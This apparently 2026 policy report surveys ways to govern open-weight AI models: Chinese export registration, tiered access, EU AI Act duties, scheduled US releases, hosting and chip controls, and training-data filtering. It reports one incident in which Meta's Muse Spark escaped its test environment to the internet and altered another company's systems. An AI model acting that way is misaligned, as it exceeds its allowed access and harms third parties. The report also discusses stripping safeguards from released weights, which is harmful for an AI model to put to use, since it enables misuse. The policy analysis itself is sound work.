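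One part of the plan took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register in advance any export of the listed technologies, such as licensing model weights to foreign users. On 20 November, five days after the public comment period ended, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the requirement's scope as unsettled. ChinaTalk suspects that a question on the registration form about exports without a contract refers to open releases. The requirement did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, although the K3 model it came from is well over the 2-trillion threshold. The draft may have encouraged quick releases, because anything already public when the final rules arrive will be exempt.

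Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. They connect these changes to the draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. But Zhipu was already reviewing security and warning organisations about flaws before it published GLM-5.3 in August, so the developers probably had their own reasons. CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

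A Chinese licensing requirement could therefore block a dangerous open model that an American ban could not. China would apply it for its own reasons, which include protecting trade secrets and strategic advantage. None of the AI prohibitions Akin lists covers assistance with biological weapons, and a small model good at biology might not exceed any of the thresholds.

### Tiered release after a risk assessment

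A government could attach stricter conditions to more dangerous models rather than apply a single cutoff. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels developed this idea in a July 2025 paper by Özcan and colleagues. Under their proposal, developers could publish most models freely. A model above a defined safety threshold but with clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose identity and security the developer had checked, as happens with medical databases such as UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, where they could use the model without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

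The scheme requires someone to set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes do most of this work, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and power grids. At present each developer decides alone, and the results are inconsistent. For example, in 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under extra protection because it might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks.

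A safety institute would have to test the most dangerous version of the model that a skilled user could make, because testing how often the original refuses would tell it very little. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after OpenAI released it. OpenAI had expected this and tested altered versions of its own before deciding to release the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, but presented no comparable tests.

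The restricted tiers would be hard to keep closed if researchers could download the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 vetted laboratories hold a copy of a dangerous model and that each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 87%. Sandboxes are much safer, but a model that people can use only in a sandbox is a closed model with academic users.

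The European Union has gone furthest in putting conditions into law. Its AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements unless their model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The last two duties make less sense for open weights, since the developer can't see what users do with private copies and anyone can download the weights for free. The EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that monitoring is difficult after an open release, so it emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code.

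Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have been published, this would remove only the official copies. The largest Chinese models are above the 10²⁵ threshold, so the law's duties should apply if their developers offer them in Europe, but a developer with no office or customers there may ignore a fine. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes far less.

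In the United States, the August exemption for open models leaves a gap in government review. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a hacking test because a contractor had misconfigured the environment, and then altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the review should cover open-weight models.

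### Scheduled release behind the frontier

American labs rarely publish even their old models, partly because they fear distillation. Frontier labs want an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security and against the copying of their models. In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed granting it on the condition that labs using it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York that backs the proposal, summarises it in its *New Policy Memo*.

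Some authors want American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5% for American ones. By April 2026, models from Chinese labs handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. A business can't plan around an American release that may have no successor. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, supports the same goal for safety reasons. He argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority because it will otherwise leave the field to China.

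The length of the delay would decide whether the plan worked. Chinese open models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months. If American labs published their models a year late, they would be five to eight months behind the Chinese ones, and few people would switch to them. A six-month delay would make them competitive but would give defenders little time. The Manhattan paper acknowledges that the range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

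While China keeps publishing open models, an American release of equal strength adds only modest danger, because an attacker already has an alternative. That could change if Beijing began refusing licences. Scheduled American releases would then be the main source of strong open models, and the safety of the arrangement would depend entirely on the independent evaluation. The evaluators would need the power to stop a release even when customers and investors were counting on it. A lab could also avoid the obligation by not using the antitrust exemption, but it would then give up the cooperation it had asked for.

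### Limits on hosting and chips

Governments can also let developers publish models and instead control the machines that large models run on. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce risk after publication, but only if they apply at the right points in the supply chain.

Hosted services are the easiest to regulate. Most people who use a large open model send requests to a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Together AI, which runs the model on its own servers. A law could require these hosts to run classifiers on the strongest models, verify customers and report dangerous requests, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their own models. The attackers in the documented cases mostly chose convenient hosted services, so such a law would probably catch some of them.

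A more careful attacker would rent a bare server and load the weights privately. The rental company could check the customer's identity, but it normally can't see what the customer asks the model. Identity checks would still help investigators after an attack, and might deter people who don't want to be identified. They wouldn't affect a customer who used a foreign cloud company that doesn't check identities, or who already owned the hardware.

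Controls on chip sales apply earlier, by making the next open model harder to train. Anthropic supports them mainly to keep authoritarian governments from building the most powerful AI, and regards less misuse of open-weight models as an indirect benefit. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so controlling their sale is much more practical than trying to stop the spread of model files. However, the controls do not affect weights that are already public, and limits on large servers cannot prevent people from running a model small enough for a laptop.

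### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

All of these measures try to control who gets a model. Developers could instead publish models with less knowledge of how to cause mass harm. If that worked, it would also protect against misuse of private copies, which is why people who want open models to remain available are so interested in it.

The main evidence is the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and AISI. They trained several versions of their model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered versions, a program first flagged documents containing terms associated with biological threats, and a small language model then classified each flagged document as one to keep or remove. Running the language model only on flagged documents kept the added computation small.

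The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and they resisted relearning the subject more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training. An attacker must find suitable text and teach the model the subject, rather than simply undo a refusal.

The study tested knowledge with written questions, so it doesn't show how much harder filtering would make laboratory work. Someone might also get around much of the protection by including the right scientific papers in a request. This weakness matters more for a strong model, which can reason from general biology to conclusions that no single document in its training data contained. Developers also train large models on far more text than the study used. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 28 times as many, so a filter with the same error rate would let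 through many more dangerous documents.

Later experiments have given mixed results. In August 2025 Anthropic filtered material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a small model. The model's score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, a much weaker effect than in *Deep Ignorance*, and did no measurable harm to its general skills. Because even the unfiltered model scored close to guessing, the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

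Developers could also keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model during training, then delete that part before publication and reserve the complete model for vetted users. This could tolerate labelling mistakes better than a filter, because knowledge from dangerous text that nobody labelled may still end up in the removable part. In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic tested the method by removing biology knowledge from a model of 254 million parameters. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did after a standard method of erasing knowledge from a finished model. Amodei has since cited work on such modular training by Anthropic and the software company AE Studio as a promising way to make open models safer. But the 2025 test model was about eleven thousand times smaller than Kimi K3.

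Özcan and colleagues describe further techniques, including training a model to resist tampering and encrypting its parameters so that only authorised users can modify it. They call these techniques early-stage, and researchers still don't know whether erased knowledge stays erased when a determined attacker retrains the model.

Filtering seems most useful for biology, where the dangerous material is a small and fairly distinct part of what a model learns. Filtering is much harder for hacking, as Moonshot's modest results with K3.1 Pro show. If a follower filters its training documents but also distills from an unfiltered model, its own model could regain some of the missing knowledge from the unfiltered model's answers. Only a developer's own government can require it to filter, and a single strong unfiltered release would give attackers an alternative.

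### The case for openness and Anthropic's reply

The July talk of restrictions drew a broad response from industry. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had 25 initial signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed within days. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei published a reply on 27 July.

The letter's economic argument is that open models let a hospital, university or start-up build on advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They also create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and software firms, since any of them can offer or improve the same model. Many of the signatories would profit from this, including Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Microsoft, which rents them out. But customers do benefit, and Amodei agrees that open weights widen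 access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

The signatories also warn that if only a few companies control advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure. The June shutdown of Anthropic's best models supports this warning. But open weights do less to reduce concentrated power than the letter suggests. The strongest open models come from a handful of Chinese companies, whose government may soon require licenses for their releases, and running those models takes chips that a few other companies make and rent out. Users are only sure to keep the models they have already downloaded, which will slowly fall behind newer ones.

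On safety, the letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that open models let many teams look for weaknesses and fix them. Hugging Face's experience during the July break-in is good evidence for the first argument. In support of the second, outside researchers can study an open model in ways that no closed service allows, and *Deep Ignorance* came from a group that publishes its models for this purpose.

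Open models are only partly comparable to open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix, and attackers can no longer exploit the flaw on systems where it is installed. The developer of an open model can also publish a better version after someone finds a weakness in its safeguards, but attackers will keep using the old one. Scrutiny improves the next model and helps honest users, but it doesn't make existing copies safer.

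Amodei disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defences take years even in the best case. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* responds to such fears by pointing to obstacles that text can't remove, such as the need for laboratory skill, materials and equipment, and the screening of orders. The 2025 laboratory trial supports this argument for novices using the models of the time, but is less reassuring about trained biologists or the models of 2027. The screening the argument relies on is also still incomplete.

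The Wilson Center adds that closed models can supply much of the same text and that foreign open models will stay available whatever Washington does. The first claim leaves out the refusals and monitoring that come with a closed service. The second is a strong objection to rules that bind only American developers, but a weaker one to rules that China also adopts. Beijing's October draft makes Chinese adoption less far-fetched than it looked in the summer.

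Anthropic proposes mandatory testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei says testing should be used to determine whether open models pose more risk, rather than assuming the answer. He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it has as much to lose as anyone.

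Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, considers this effectively a ban, proposed by a company that has never released an open-weight model. He has a point about the strongest models. If, to pass, a model must stay safe after a skilled user has altered it, an open model with dangerous abilities will fail, while a closed model with the same abilities may pass because classifiers and account checks protect it.

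But open models would be treated differently because their developers can do less after release. A test that ignored this would not be neutral either, because it would count safeguards that users can remove. The signatories ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", and OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss show that an open model can pass a demanding assessment when its abilities are limited. That leaves open what a developer should do with a model that fails. Anthropic's answer is to withhold it, and a government unwilling to require that has little reason to require the test.
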